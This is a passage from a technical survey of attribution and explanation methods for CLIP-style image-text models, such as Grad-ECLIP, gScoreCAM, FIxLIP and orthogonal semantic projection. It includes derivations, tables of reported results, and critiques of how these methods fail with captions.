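$$s(x,t) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}$$

where $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of the value vector for patch $i$. Each patch now has its own term, which is again its attention times $w\cdot v_i$.

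Zhao and colleagues then replace the attention weight. The original weights come from a softmax, an exponential formula that exaggerates differences between patches. Grad-ECLIP instead takes the dot products of the class token's query $q$ with the patches' keys $k_i$ and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $\Phi$ for this rescaling, the map is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad \lambda_i = \Phi(q\cdot k_i)$$

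An invented example with four patches shows how much this changes:

| Patch | Query-key score | Softmax weight | Grad-ECLIP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 10 | 0.867 | 1.00 |
| Dog's body | 8 | 0.117 | 0.75 |
| Frisbee | 6 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 2 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The frisbee would be almost invisible in a map made with softmax weights, but it can stand out with the rescaled weights if its value vector fits the caption. Zhao and colleagues argue that softmax selects only the strongest location even when several hold useful information. They found that maps with softmax weights looked like plain attention maps, while maps with no spatial weights had more noise around objects. In their deletion and insertion tests, the rescaled weights did better than no spatial weights.

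With this change, the map no longer follows the model's arithmetic. If CLIP gave the frisbee a weight of 0.016, the frisbee contributed little through that layer, and a weight of 0.50 overstates its role. Zhao and colleagues also treat the attention layer's heads as one when they make a map. With the original heads, the maps included more of the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate heads help CLIP take in context, so the cleaner map may leave out something the model uses.

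The maps change with the caption, at least in the chosen examples. In one picture, "holding" highlights a person's hands, while "standing" highlights the legs and some upright sticks in the background.

The same steps give a map over the words. CLIP's text encoder collects the caption's meaning in a token that marks the end of the text, and this token takes the place of the class token. The channel weights are the gradient of the match score with respect to the end token's attention output, and the value vectors belong to the words. The gradient depends on the picture, so the same caption can get different word values with different pictures. Zhao and colleagues add up the text maps from the last eight layers, which worked better in their tests than using only the last layer or all twelve. For "A dog is playing with frisbee" and a matching photograph, "dog" and "frisbee" get the highest values.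 The word map and the image map are separate, so neither shows which region matches "frisbee".

### LeGrad

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the attention weights and uses only their gradients as the map. Bousselham and colleagues found that CLIP's attention is often concentrated on a few background patches whatever the caption, and that the gradients there are small. At each layer, they average all the token vectors, take the dot product with the caption's embedding and compute the gradient of the result with respect to that layer's attention weights. They then set negative gradients to zero and average over heads and layers. For SigLIP, they apply the pooling layer to each layer's patches and use the gradient with respect to the pooling attention instead. In their tests, LeGrad processed 96 images per second, against 21 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.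 Its maps overlapped object outlines by 58.7 per cent, against 40.3 per cent for the patch decomposition of Gandelsman and colleagues. But Gandelsman and colleagues report 54.5 per cent for their method, so part of LeGrad's lead may come from differences in set-up. LeGrad also doesn't explain the match score itself, because the score doesn't use averages of tokens from intermediate layers.

### Using the model's own channels as masks

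gScoreCAM combines gradients with hiding. Chen, Li and colleagues published it in 2022, mainly for the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design built from convolutions. The last convolutional layer of the model they used most has 3,072 channels. Each channel is a 12 × 12 grid of values that shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. An earlier method, ScoreCAM, enlarges each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a soft mask, and measures how well the masked image matches the caption. It then adds up the channels, with more weight on those whose masked images scored higher. That takes 3,073 runs per map.

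Chen and colleagues keep only the 300 channels with the highest average gradients. Finding these channels takes one forward and one backward pass, and scoring the masked images takes 300 more runs. The caption affects both the gradients and the scores. Because the masks come from the model, the map is the same every time.

They tested the maps on COCO by drawing a box around each map's largest bright area. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together.

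| Method | Correct boxes (%) | Forward passes | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 20.8 | 301 | 7.4 |
| ScoreCAM | 20.4 | 3,073 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| RISE | 7.3 | 8,001 | 166.6 |

gScoreCAM is as accurate as ScoreCAM and more than seven times faster. The choice of 300 is a compromise, since 100 channels gave 19.3 per cent and 500 gave 20.9. Picking 300 channels at random still gave 18.6 per cent, so most of the accuracy comes from using the model's channels as masks, and the gradients add about two points. On CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, a Vision Transformer, gScoreCAM scored 12.7 per cent, about the same as the method of Chefer and colleagues with far fewer passes.

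Even the best result misses four boxes out of five. Some of the errors may come from CLIP itself, because a map can't outline an object that the model barely uses. The 12 × 12 grid is also coarse for small objects. The test measures how well a map finds objects, not how well it explains a score.

### Squeezing out information

Information-bottleneck methods add noise inside the encoder to find the least information that still matches the caption. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts the idea to CLIP. It replaces the output $h$ of a middle layer with $\lambda\odot h+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. A value of 1 in $\lambda$ keeps the original signal and 0 replaces it with noise. For each image-caption pair, $\lambda$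 is adjusted to keep the cosine with the caption high while letting through as little information as possible. The places where the signal survives form the map, and the same procedure on the text encoder gives a map over words. This takes about 100 forward passes, or 1.2 seconds per pair in the paper's tests. However, the maps depend on the choice of layer, the noise strength and the weight of the penalty on information. A lower weight enlarges the highlighted area, so the user partly controls its size.

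Zhao and colleagues timed several of these methods on the same graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image | Where the caption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.017 | Gradient of the score |
| Attention times gradient (GAME) | 0.023 | Gradient of the score |
| Information bottleneck | 0.58 | Every step of the search for $\lambda$ |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.94 | Final comparison with patches |
| RISE | 6.24 | Score of every masked image |

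CLIP Surgery is surprisingly slow for a method with no backward pass. Its running time may include encoding many text templates, which a user could encode once and store for reuse.

*What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) returns to comparing final patch vectors directly with text, but it uses the vectors of single words and averages over 25 shifted copies of the image. CLIP's match score, however, uses neither the final patch vectors nor the final word vectors.

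## Linking single words to single regions

A map for the caption "a dog and a car" can highlight both the dog and the car in a photograph, but it doesn't show which word each one matched. Second-order attribution can show this because it gives a value to each pair of a word and a region.

### Why one map per caption is not enough

As a simplification, suppose the image embedding is the sum of one vector for the dog's region and one for the car's, $u_D + u_C$. Suppose also that the caption embedding is the sum of a vector for each noun, $v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{car}}$. The match score is then

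$$s = u_D\cdot v_{\text{dog}} + u_D\cdot v_{\text{car}} + u_C\cdot v_{\text{dog}} + u_C\cdot v_{\text{car}}$$

Every term multiplies a region by a word, so no part of the score belongs to a region alone. A map for the whole caption gives the dog's region the sum of the first two terms. The table shows invented values for two models.

| Region | Model A, "dog" | Model A, "car" | Model B, "dog" | Model B, "car" | Value in either map |
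|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Car | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Model B matches each object with the wrong word, but both models produce a score of 0.16 and the same image map. Each word's values also add up to 0.08 in both models, so the word maps are the same. Methods such as Grad-ECLIP, which produce one map for the image and another for the words, therefore can't distinguish the two models.

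A separate map for the caption "a dog" would explain the score of that caption rather than the original one, and a word can have a different effect in a longer text, as "dog" does in "hot dog".

### From four scores to a table of pairs

Moeller and colleagues derive the pair values from the model's gradients. They need a blank version of each input, for which they use a black image $x_0$ and a caption $t_0$ made only of padding tokens, the filler that normally follows a short caption. As before, $u(x)$ and $v(t)$ are the embeddings scaled to length one. The derivation starts from four match scores:

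$$D = \big[s(x,t) - s(x_0,t)\big] - \big[s(x,t_0) - s(x_0,t_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the picture's content adds to the score for the real caption, and the second is what it adds for a blank caption. Their difference $D$ is the part of the score that requires both the picture and the caption.

The difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its derivative along a path from one to the other. Applying this rule once to the caption and once to the image turns $D$ into a double integral:

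$$D = \sum_{i,j}\int_{t_0}^{t}\int_{x_0}^{x} \frac{\partial^2 s(x',t')}{\partial x'_i\,\partial t'_j}\; dx'_i\, dt'_j$$

Here $i$ runs over the entries of the image input and $j$ over those of the caption input. The score is $\sum_k u_k(x')\,v_k(t')$, and the two encoders share no information, so each factor depends on only one of the two inputs. The double integral therefore separates into a product of two single ones:

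$$D = \sum_k \left(\sum_i \int_{x_0}^{x} \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x'_i}\,dx'_i\right)\left(\sum_j \int_{t_0}^{t} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial t'_j}\,dt'_j\right)$$

This step would fail for a model in which words and patches exchange information before the final comparison.

Moeller and colleagues take the straight path $x(\alpha) = x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. Along it, each $dx'_i$ becomes the constant $(x-x_0)_i$ times $d\alpha$, and what remains inside the integral is the encoder's average sensitivity along the path. A table of all such sensitivities, one for each entry of the embedding and each entry of the input, is an integrated Jacobian:

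$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial u_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial u_k(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i}$$

The caption has a corresponding Jacobian $J^t$. Together they give the table of pairs:

$$A_{ij} = (x-x_0)_i \left(\sum_k J^x_{ki}\, J^t_{kj}\right)(t-t_0)_j, \qquad \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = D$$

The equality is exact apart from the error of replacing the integrals with $N$ steps.

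Let $a_i$ be the vector for image entry $i$, with entries $(x-x_0)_i\,J^x_{ki}$, and define $b_j$ in the same way for the caption. The formula then becomes $A_{ij} = a_i\cdot b_j$. The vectors $a_i$ add up to $u(x)-u(x_0)$, the change in the image embedding between the black picture and the real one. The method thus divides the change in each embedding among the parts of its input, then compares every part of the image with every part of the caption. The vectors $a_i$ do not depend on the caption, so software can reuse them for other captions.

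### Which layer to start from

Each patch and each word is represented by a vector with hundreds of entries, so a table with a value for every pair of entries would be very large. Because the values are additive, Moeller and colleagues sum them to get one value for each pair of patch and word. For a 14 × 14 grid and a caption of $S$ tokens, this leaves $14 \times 14 \times S$ values.

The method starts from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, rather than from the pixels, and uses 50 steps. The choice of layer matters because ordinary backpropagation needs one backward pass per embedding entry at each step, so 512 entries and 50 steps require 25,600 passes per encoder. This is practical when each pass covers only the end of the network.

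Möller (also spelled Moeller), Nikolaev and Padó (2023) first developed the method for pairs of sentences, in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*. They measured how far the sum of the pair values was from the score. In one sentence encoder, the average error was 0.005 with 50 steps when starting from layer 9. Starting from layer 7, it took 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had still not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. In another encoder of the same depth, the error settled for every layer, so the number of steps needed varies a lot between models.

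Starting from a late layer takes less computation, but the values are less closely tied to image locations. By the second-to-last layer, the patches have exchanged information, and any information that has already reached the class token is not assigned to any patch.

### Reading maps from the table

A user can find the regions linked to "dog" by adding up the values for that word's tokens at each patch. To find the words linked to a region, the user adds up the values for that region's patches at each word. These maps are consistent with one another because they all come from the same table.

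Adding up all the words gives an ordinary map with one value per patch:

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = a_i\cdot\big(v(t)-v(t_0)\big)$$

This is the map for the caption's score minus the blank caption's score. The blank caption is a foil, like the empty string in CLIP Surgery. Subtracting its score removes most of what all captions share, provided that the blank caption's embedding is similar to those of real captions.

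A word can also have a high value with an object that it doesn't name. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares such values with the results of a well-known 1999 eye-tracking experiment. In that experiment, people saw a boy, a cake and some toys while listening to a sentence. When they heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before anyone mentioned it. After "the boy will move", they had no such preference, because all the objects could be moved.

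Shankar and colleagues used the 18 original pictures and added up the pair values for the words up to each point in the sentence. They set negative totals to zero and scaled the rest to add up to one. They then measured how far the value for the target object, such as the cake, exceeded the average for the other objects. Before the noun, this lead was 0.23 to 0.32 larger for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" in the four CLIP models they tried, and the difference was statistically significant in all four. At the noun itself, the difference was no longer significant in any of the models.

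The researchers argue that "cake" can't influence the earlier values, because CLIP's text encoder lets each token take in only the tokens before it. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the value for "eat" measures the word's effect on the embedding of the whole sentence, and that effect can depend on the words that follow. Encoding "the boy will eat" as a separate caption would rule out any influence from "cake".

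### Whether blank inputs score near zero

The pair values add up to $D$, not to the match score $s$. Moeller and colleagues treat the two as approximately equal, which requires the three scores with blank inputs to be near zero. If all three equal some number $c$, the pair values add up to $s - c$. For a typical matching score of 0.30, this sum is the whole score if $c$ is zero, half of it if $c$ is 0.15, and a third if $c$ is 0.20.

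Evidence on the size of $c$ is mixed. The two earlier estimates for ordinary photographs and arbitrary captions were near zero, from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, and about 0.15, from the figures of Liang and colleagues. Neither estimate is for a black image, but Liang and colleagues found that even random noise produces embeddings within a narrow cone, so a black image may well score about as high as an unrelated photograph.

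Shankar and colleagues write that the blank scores can be ignored in practice, but the 2024 test they cite used sentence encoders, which have no modality gap. For CLIP, checking this is safer and takes only two extra encodings, one of the black image and one of the blank caption.

Rearranging the definition of $D$ shows what the table leaves out when the blank scores are not zero:

$$s(x,t) = D + s(x_0,t) + \big[s(x,t_0)-s(x_0,t_0)\big]$$

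The bracket contains the picture's effect on the score for a blank caption. A region that makes the image resemble captions in general contributes to this effect, but the table leaves that contribution out. The omission doesn't matter for finding which word a region matches, but it does matter for predicting the score after hiding part of the picture. Baniecki and colleagues suspect it is one reason the method predicted these scores poorly in their tests.

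Möller and colleagues avoided the approximation in their work on sentences by subtracting the blank input's embedding from every other embedding. The blank input then has the zero vector, so any score that involves it is exactly zero. But the subtraction changes all the other scores as well, and cosines aren't defined for a zero vector, so they had to switch to plain dot products and retrain the model. Their best retrained model had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the benchmark's similarity ratings, against 0.876 for the standard version. For CLIP, the shifted score would be

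$$\big(u(x)-u(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(v(t)-v(t_0)\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives $D$. The table of pairs therefore explains the score CLIP uses only approximately, although it exactly explains a score that CLIP doesn't use.

### Patch-to-patch values for two images

The derivation doesn't require either input to be text, so it also works with the image encoder on both sides. It then gives a value for each pair of patches, one from each image. Two 14 × 14 grids have 196 × 196 = 38,416 such pairs. A user can draw a box around an object in one image and add up the values for its patches to see which parts of the other image match it.

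A caption is a short list of words whose meanings the reader already knows, but when two images are compared, both consist of unlabelled regions. For the ring and necklace discussed earlier, the values could show that the ring's black parts match the necklace's black parts, but the user would still have to work out that the shared feature is colour.

The two-image table also removes an oddity of ordinary maps, which change when the explained image and the reference swap places. Swapping the images in the table only turns rows into columns. Adding up each row gives a map for one image, and adding up each column gives a map for the other.

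The assumption about blank inputs doesn't hold for two images. The same black image serves as the blank on both sides, so its score with itself is 1. Liang and colleagues' average cosine for two photographs is 0.47. If the black image had that cosine with each photograph, the pair values for two photographs with a similarity of 0.60 would add up to 0.60 − 0.47 − 0.47 + 1 = 0.66. This is close to the real score only because the terms involving the black image nearly cancel.

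### Hiding patches and words together

Pair values don't have to come from gradients. InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis introduced in 2023, hides random patches and random words at the same time and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Let $z^x$ be a list with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one, and $z^t$ the same for words. The formula is

$$\hat s = \sum_{i,j} z^x_i\, W_{ij}\, z^t_j + c$$

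where $W_{ij}$ is the value of patch $i$ paired with word $j$. The fit gives more weight to masked inputs that are still similar to the originals.

Moeller and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version, which needed a lot of tuning before the fit became stable. Their version identified important words well but not important patches. They suspect that 1,000 masked pairs are too few for so many patches. The numbers support this, since 196 patches and 10 tokens require 1,960 weights, about twice the number of scores. The formula also has no term for the effect of a single patch or word, so the pair weights have to absorb any such effect.

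FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, adds the missing terms. It treats the patches and words as players in a cooperative game. A mask $M$ is the set of players that stay visible, and the payoff $\nu(M)$ is the match score of the masked image and masked caption. To hide a word, Baniecki and colleagues make the text encoder's attention skip it, and they leave the markers at the start and end of the caption in place. They approximate the payoff by

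$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The constant $e_0$ stands for the score with everything hidden, so the method doesn't have to assume this score is zero. Each player has its own value $e_i$, and each pair has a value $e_{ij}$ that counts only when both players are visible. A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches.

The earlier example of a dog on a lawn is small enough to fit exactly. The score was 0.15 with both regions hidden, 0.27 with only the dog visible, 0.22 with only the grass and 0.27 with both. This gives $e_0 = 0.15$, 0.12 for the dog, 0.07 for the grass, and

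$$e_{\text{dog, grass}} = 0.27 - 0.27 - 0.22 + 0.15 = -0.07$$

The negative pair value means that the two regions partly substitute for each other. The calculation combines four scores with the same signs as in $D$, but for two regions instead of a whole image and a whole caption.

With more players, no formula of this kind fits every mask, so FIxLIP looks for the best compromise. Each player stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the values minimise the average squared error over such masks:

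$$F_p(e) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\big[(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M))^2\big]$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives every possible mask equal weight, and a higher $p$ gives more weight to masks that keep most of the input. At the best fit, each $e_{ij}$ is the four-score difference for that pair, averaged over random masks of all the other players. Game theorists call these averages weighted Banzhaf interactions. In one comparison, values fitted at $p=0.7$ still predicted scores well for masks drawn at 0.3, but values fitted at 0.3 did much worse on masks drawn at 0.7.

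Baniecki and colleagues also prove that one can turn the pairs back into an ordinary map with one value per player:

$$\phi_i = e_i + p\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}$$

Each pair value is multiplied by $p$, the probability that the other region in the pair is visible. The average effect is therefore $0.12 - 0.07p$ for the dog and $0.07 - 0.07p$ for the grass, as in the earlier discussion of how much of the image to leave visible.

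The conversion loses information because a player's own value and its pair values can have opposite signs. In a photograph of an elephant and a white bird, the word "bird" had a negative value of its own, but the pair it formed with the patch showing the bird had a positive value. The word matched its region even though removing it might have raised the score.

### Counting the pairs

For CLIP with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, there are 226 players and $226 \times 225/2 = 25{,}425$ pairs:

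| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Word with patch | 196 × 30 = 5,880 |
| Patch with patch | 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 |
| Word with word | 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 |

Counting the 226 single values and the constant, the fit has 25,652 unknowns, so it needs at least that many scores. Baniecki and colleagues use two shortcuts for large models. The first is to keep only the 5,880 pairs that join a word and a patch. The second is to make an ordinary map, keep the 72 players with the strongest values, and fit the 2,556 pairs among them.

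The shortcut with 72 players could discard some of the most informative regions. If a region strongly matches one word and strongly conflicts with another, its value in the ordinary map may be near zero, and the shortcut would drop it before the method examined its pairs.

### Many scores from few encodings

The image and caption encoders are independent, so FIxLIP can encode each masked image and masked caption once, then compare every masked image with every masked caption. With $m$ of each, $2m$ encodings give $m^2$ scores. For example, a thousand of each give a million scores from 2,000 encodings, whereas a million separately drawn pairs would need two million encodings.

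Software can draw the image masks and caption masks separately because each player (an image region or a word) is hidden independently. Shapley interactions, a better-known alternative, weight masks by the total number of visible players. Nobody has shown that those weights can be split between the image and the caption in this way.

The $m^2$ scores are less informative than $m^2$ independent ones because they reuse the same masks. Let $V$ be the variance of the squared error for a single random mask. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the variance of the average error under their scheme satisfies

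$$\frac{V}{m^2} \le \text{Var} \le \frac{2V}{m}$$

The proof contains an exact expression that gives a tighter limit. Split $V$ into a part $V_I$ that depends only on the image mask, a part $V_T$ that depends only on the caption mask, and a part $V_{IT}$ that depends on their combination. The expression then simplifies to

$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_I + V_T}{m} + \frac{V_{IT}}{m^2}$$

The variance is therefore at most $V/m$, which is the variance from averaging $m$ independent scores. Those would also take $2m$ encodings, so the scheme's variance is never higher than that of ordinary sampling for the same amount of encoding. It is much lower if most of the error depends on the particular combination of image mask and caption mask.

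On SigLIP 2, the scheme made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure, including the fitting, about five times faster. These speedups are for a fixed number of scores, not a fixed accuracy, so the practical gain is probably smaller. In their main experiments, Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores per explanation with this scheme. The version with Shapley interactions, which can't use the scheme, computed about 131,000 in a similar time.

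### "Doll" and "dollar"

Baniecki and colleagues give an example in which the caption mentions a doll, and the strongest pair value is between the token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". They comment that the model could be "right for the wrong reasons".

Ordinary maps would have made this hard to notice. A map over the words would have highlighted "doll", which looks sensible, and a map over the image would have marked a patch of printed text without showing which word it matched. CLIP does respond to writing in pictures, and the printed word starts with the same four letters as "doll", so CLIP could plausibly have matched them by spelling. A direct test would be to cover the printed word and see whether the caption's score falls more than the score of the same caption with another toy in place of the doll.

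Printed words also show the limits of using only pairs. In another picture, the printed word "town" covers more than one patch. One patch with a "T" and part of an "O" had strong pair values with both another patch of the word and the token "town". Baniecki and colleagues suggest that all three may work together. A formula with only pairs can't represent a three-way effect directly, so it has to spread the effect over the three pairs.

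### Grouping words by grammar

Text encoders often split rare words into pieces, which makes pair values hard to interpret. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in BiomedCLIP, a model trained on scientific images and their captions. Its tokenizer splits "saddle embolus" (a blood clot lodged where the main artery to the lungs divides) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP would give each piece its own value and often test captions in which "sad" is visible but "dle" is hidden.

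Their version, ParseFIxLIP, groups the pieces before the game begins. A grammar parser finds which words depend on which, and the method joins a noun with its modifiers into a single player that is shown or hidden as a whole. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. For "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the ungrouped version spread its values over the fragments and gave a lot of weight to "angiogram", the type of scan. The grouped version gave most of the value to "saddle embolus".

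The grouped explanation is easier to read, but that is partly because each group gets a single value, so values can't vary within it. A better argument for grouping is that with it, the formula also predicted BiomedCLIP's scores more accurately on 128 short captions. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was close to 0.9.

The results for captions of more than 30 words are less clear. Grouping cut the caption to fewer than 15 players, whereas the ungrouped version had more than 70, counting both tokens and patches. Rymarski and colleagues report a large advantage for grouping in adjusted $R^2$, a measure of fit that penalizes extra unknowns. For two captions, the ungrouped version's adjusted $R^2$ was below zero. But they drew 50,000 masks per explanation, so the penalty should be small. Seventy players have 2,485 single and pair values, which would lower an $R^2$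 of 0.70 only to about 0.68. They may therefore have calculated adjusted $R^2$ from far fewer masks than they used for the fit.

They also attribute the poor fit to correlations between fragments of the same word. But FIxLIP hides each fragment independently, so the masks contain no such correlation. The number of unknowns and the meaningless partial words are therefore likelier causes.

When Rymarski and colleagues removed or restored players in order of importance, the ungrouped version did slightly better on long captions. They suggest that it reflected the model's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping is designed to hide. But if BiomedCLIP does respond to those words, a faithful explanation should show it.

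The groups also depend on the parser. In one caption about a breast nodule, the parser put "breast" and "nodule" into separate groups, so the explanation had no single value for the finding a doctor would look for.

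## What goes wrong when the reference is a caption

Attribution maps for captions go wrong in more ways than maps for class labels. A classifier's labels come from a fixed list, and the classifier trains on many examples of each. A caption can name an object that isn't in the picture, give the wrong colour, describe where one thing stands relative to another, or run to a hundred words. Some of the problems come from the attribution method. In other cases the map is accurate, but the model matched the picture to the caption for a reason the user didn't expect, which a better attribution method can't fix.

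### Captions that name something absent

Every map has a strongest region, even when the caption names something that isn't in the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods highlight the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog when given the word "sheep". Software makes this look worse by rescaling each map to the same range, so weak values appear as bright as strong ones.

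The rest of the problem comes from overlap between caption embeddings. Let $A$ be a caption for an object in the picture and $B$ a caption for an absent one, with an angle $\theta$ between their embeddings. The embedding of $B$ splits into a part along $v(A)$ and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$v(B) = \cos\theta\; v(A) + v_\perp$$

If a map depends linearly on the caption's embedding, it splits in the same way:

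$$\text{map}_B = \cos\theta\;\text{map}_A + \text{map}_\perp$$

The map for the absent object therefore contains a weaker copy of the map for the present one, though this is only approximate for methods that set negative values to zero. Bilgiç and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.59 between the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the copy is typically more than half as strong as the original. Much of that similarity has little to do with meaning, since Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between arbitrary COCO captions.

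The match score divides across the image in the same way as the map. A dog raises CLIP's score for "a cat", so a map that highlights the dog is a faithful explanation of that score. Users go wrong when they read the map as showing where the cat is.

The method that Bilgiç and colleagues propose, orthogonal semantic projection, changes the caption's embedding before making the map:

1. A language model lists 40 concepts related to the caption: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower categories. The software drops any whose embedding is too close to the caption's.
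2. The software picks the concept that overlaps most with the caption's embedding and removes the overlap. It repeats this with what remains, up to a set number of concepts.
3. It rescales the remainder to length one and uses it in place of the caption's embedding.

If the columns of $D$ are the embeddings of the chosen concepts, the remainder is

$$r = v - D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top v$$

which is at right angles to every one of them. The calculation takes a few milliseconds and needs no retraining.

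With a single concept $A$, the remainder is $v(B)-\cos\theta\,v(A)$, which is a foil with a weight of $\cos\theta$ instead of 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that $\cos\theta$ is 0.6 and the dog's region contributes 0.10 to the score for "a dog" and 0.07 to the score for "a cat". Before rescaling, the projection leaves the dog with $0.07 - 0.6\times0.10 = 0.01$, while an ordinary foil leaves it with −0.03. The dog can keep a nonzero contribution after projection because its patches can also match "a cat" along directions that "a dog" doesn't contain. The projection is guaranteed to remove only the part of the false signal along the chosen concepts, although Bilgiç and colleagues write that it removes the false signal by construction.

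To test the method, they made two maps for each of 4,276 ImageNet pictures, one for the object shown and one for a randomly chosen absent class. They measured how often a pixel on the object in the correct map had a higher value than a pixel from the rest of that map or from anywhere in the absent-class map. Chance is 50 per cent. The results for CLIP were:

| Method | Original caption (%) | After projection (%) |
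|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 52.7 | 67.7 |

The weakest methods gained most. This measure can improve because the map for the present object gets better or because the map for the absent one gets weaker. The gain seems to come mainly from the present object. Over nine combinations of method and model, the average overlap between the map and the object's outline rose from 48.2 to 51.6 per cent when the caption was right, and stayed at about 40 per cent when the caption named an absent class. The results also depend on the choice of concepts. With ImageNet's class names instead of the language model's list, three of the nine combinations did worse than with no projection.

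In one study, 200 people saw a map and guessed which object it was for. They did better when the map used the projection. However, the study's list of concepts was two objects in the picture and one absent object. A user who already knows what the picture contains could use those objects as foils.

Bilgiç and colleagues measured correlations of 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the method, between the similarity of captions and how much a map highlights for an absent object. Similarity therefore accounted for at most 12 per cent of the variation, although they argue that it directly controls the highlighting. A simple precaution is to draw the maps for "a dog" and "a cat" on the same colour scale and print both match scores beside them.

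### Objects that usually appear together

Moeller and colleagues compute values for word-region pairs, which show whether CLIP links a word to the right object when the picture contains several. On COCO, they looked for the worst failures, in which less than a fifth of a word's positive values fell inside the box around its object. They found about 200 such image-caption pairs for each of three CLIP models and sorted them by hand into five groups. In every model, about half of the failures came from scenes whose contents usually occur together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. In the other four groups, the values spilled over the edge of the box, the object was partly hidden, the model truly misidentified the object, or the scene was unusual.

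Moeller and colleagues suggest that the training task is the cause. If rackets nearly always appear on tennis courts, CLIP can match captions about rackets without distinguishing rackets from courts, and a map that marks the court would be faithful to the model. The method could also be the cause, because it starts from the second-to-last layer, where the court's patches may already contain information about the racket. Scoring the image with only the racket hidden, then with only the court hidden, would help distinguish these explanations.

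This problem also occurs with class labels. *From What to How* (2025) traces more than 220 failures of CLIP to internal components and identifies four recurring causes, one of which is accidental visual associations. CLIP with text labels was less prone to such associations than classifiers trained directly on its image embeddings.

CLIP often separates objects well in less correlated scenes. Moeller and colleagues took COCO pictures with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once and named in the caption. The value between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases. The value between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent of cases, and in 70.1 per cent after further training on COCO. They conclude that CLIP can penalise mismatches.

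Some of the negative values may come from scaling image embeddings to length one, which can make a parked car count against "a dog", as in the earlier example. Repeating the calculation with unscaled image embeddings would show how much of the effect remains.

### One wrong object in the caption

Changing a single word in a caption tests both the model and the map. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a correct caption with a plausible alternative, then checked whether the match score fell and whether the map's value between the changed word and the original object's region fell. They edited about 100 COCO captions by hand and generated others from templates, following an existing dataset, Hard Negative Captions (HNC).

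| Share of pairs in which it fell (%) | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| Value between the changed word and the object's region | 95.2 | 74.1 |

When the score doesn't fall, the model is at fault, because it rates the wrong caption at least as highly as the right one. This happened in about 11 per cent of the HNC pairs. In at least another 15 per cent, the score fell but the value for the changed word and the object did not, so CLIP responded to the error but the method recorded the response elsewhere. One possible reason is that later words take in information from earlier ones in CLIP's text encoder, so a wrong subject can lower the values of the words after it. Another is that the pair values don't add up to the whole score when blank inputs score above zero.

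### Objects the model learned poorly

Captions can name any object, including ones that were rare or poorly described in the training data. For each kind of object in COCO, Moeller and colleagues calculated the average share of a word's positive values that fell inside the object's box. For a CLIP model trained on LAION web images, this average ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom.

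Size probably explains part of this range. A map with the same value everywhere would score the fraction of the picture the box covers, which is small for a phone and large for an elephant. Snowboards also usually appear with snow, so a model can match the word "snowboard" to the snow.

Further training gives clearer evidence that the models are partly at fault. Moeller and colleagues trained them for five more rounds on COCO or on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, using the usual matching task and no information about where objects were. The table shows the median share of positive values inside the box.

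| Model | COCO, before (%) | COCO, after (%) | Flickr30k, before (%) | Flickr30k, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
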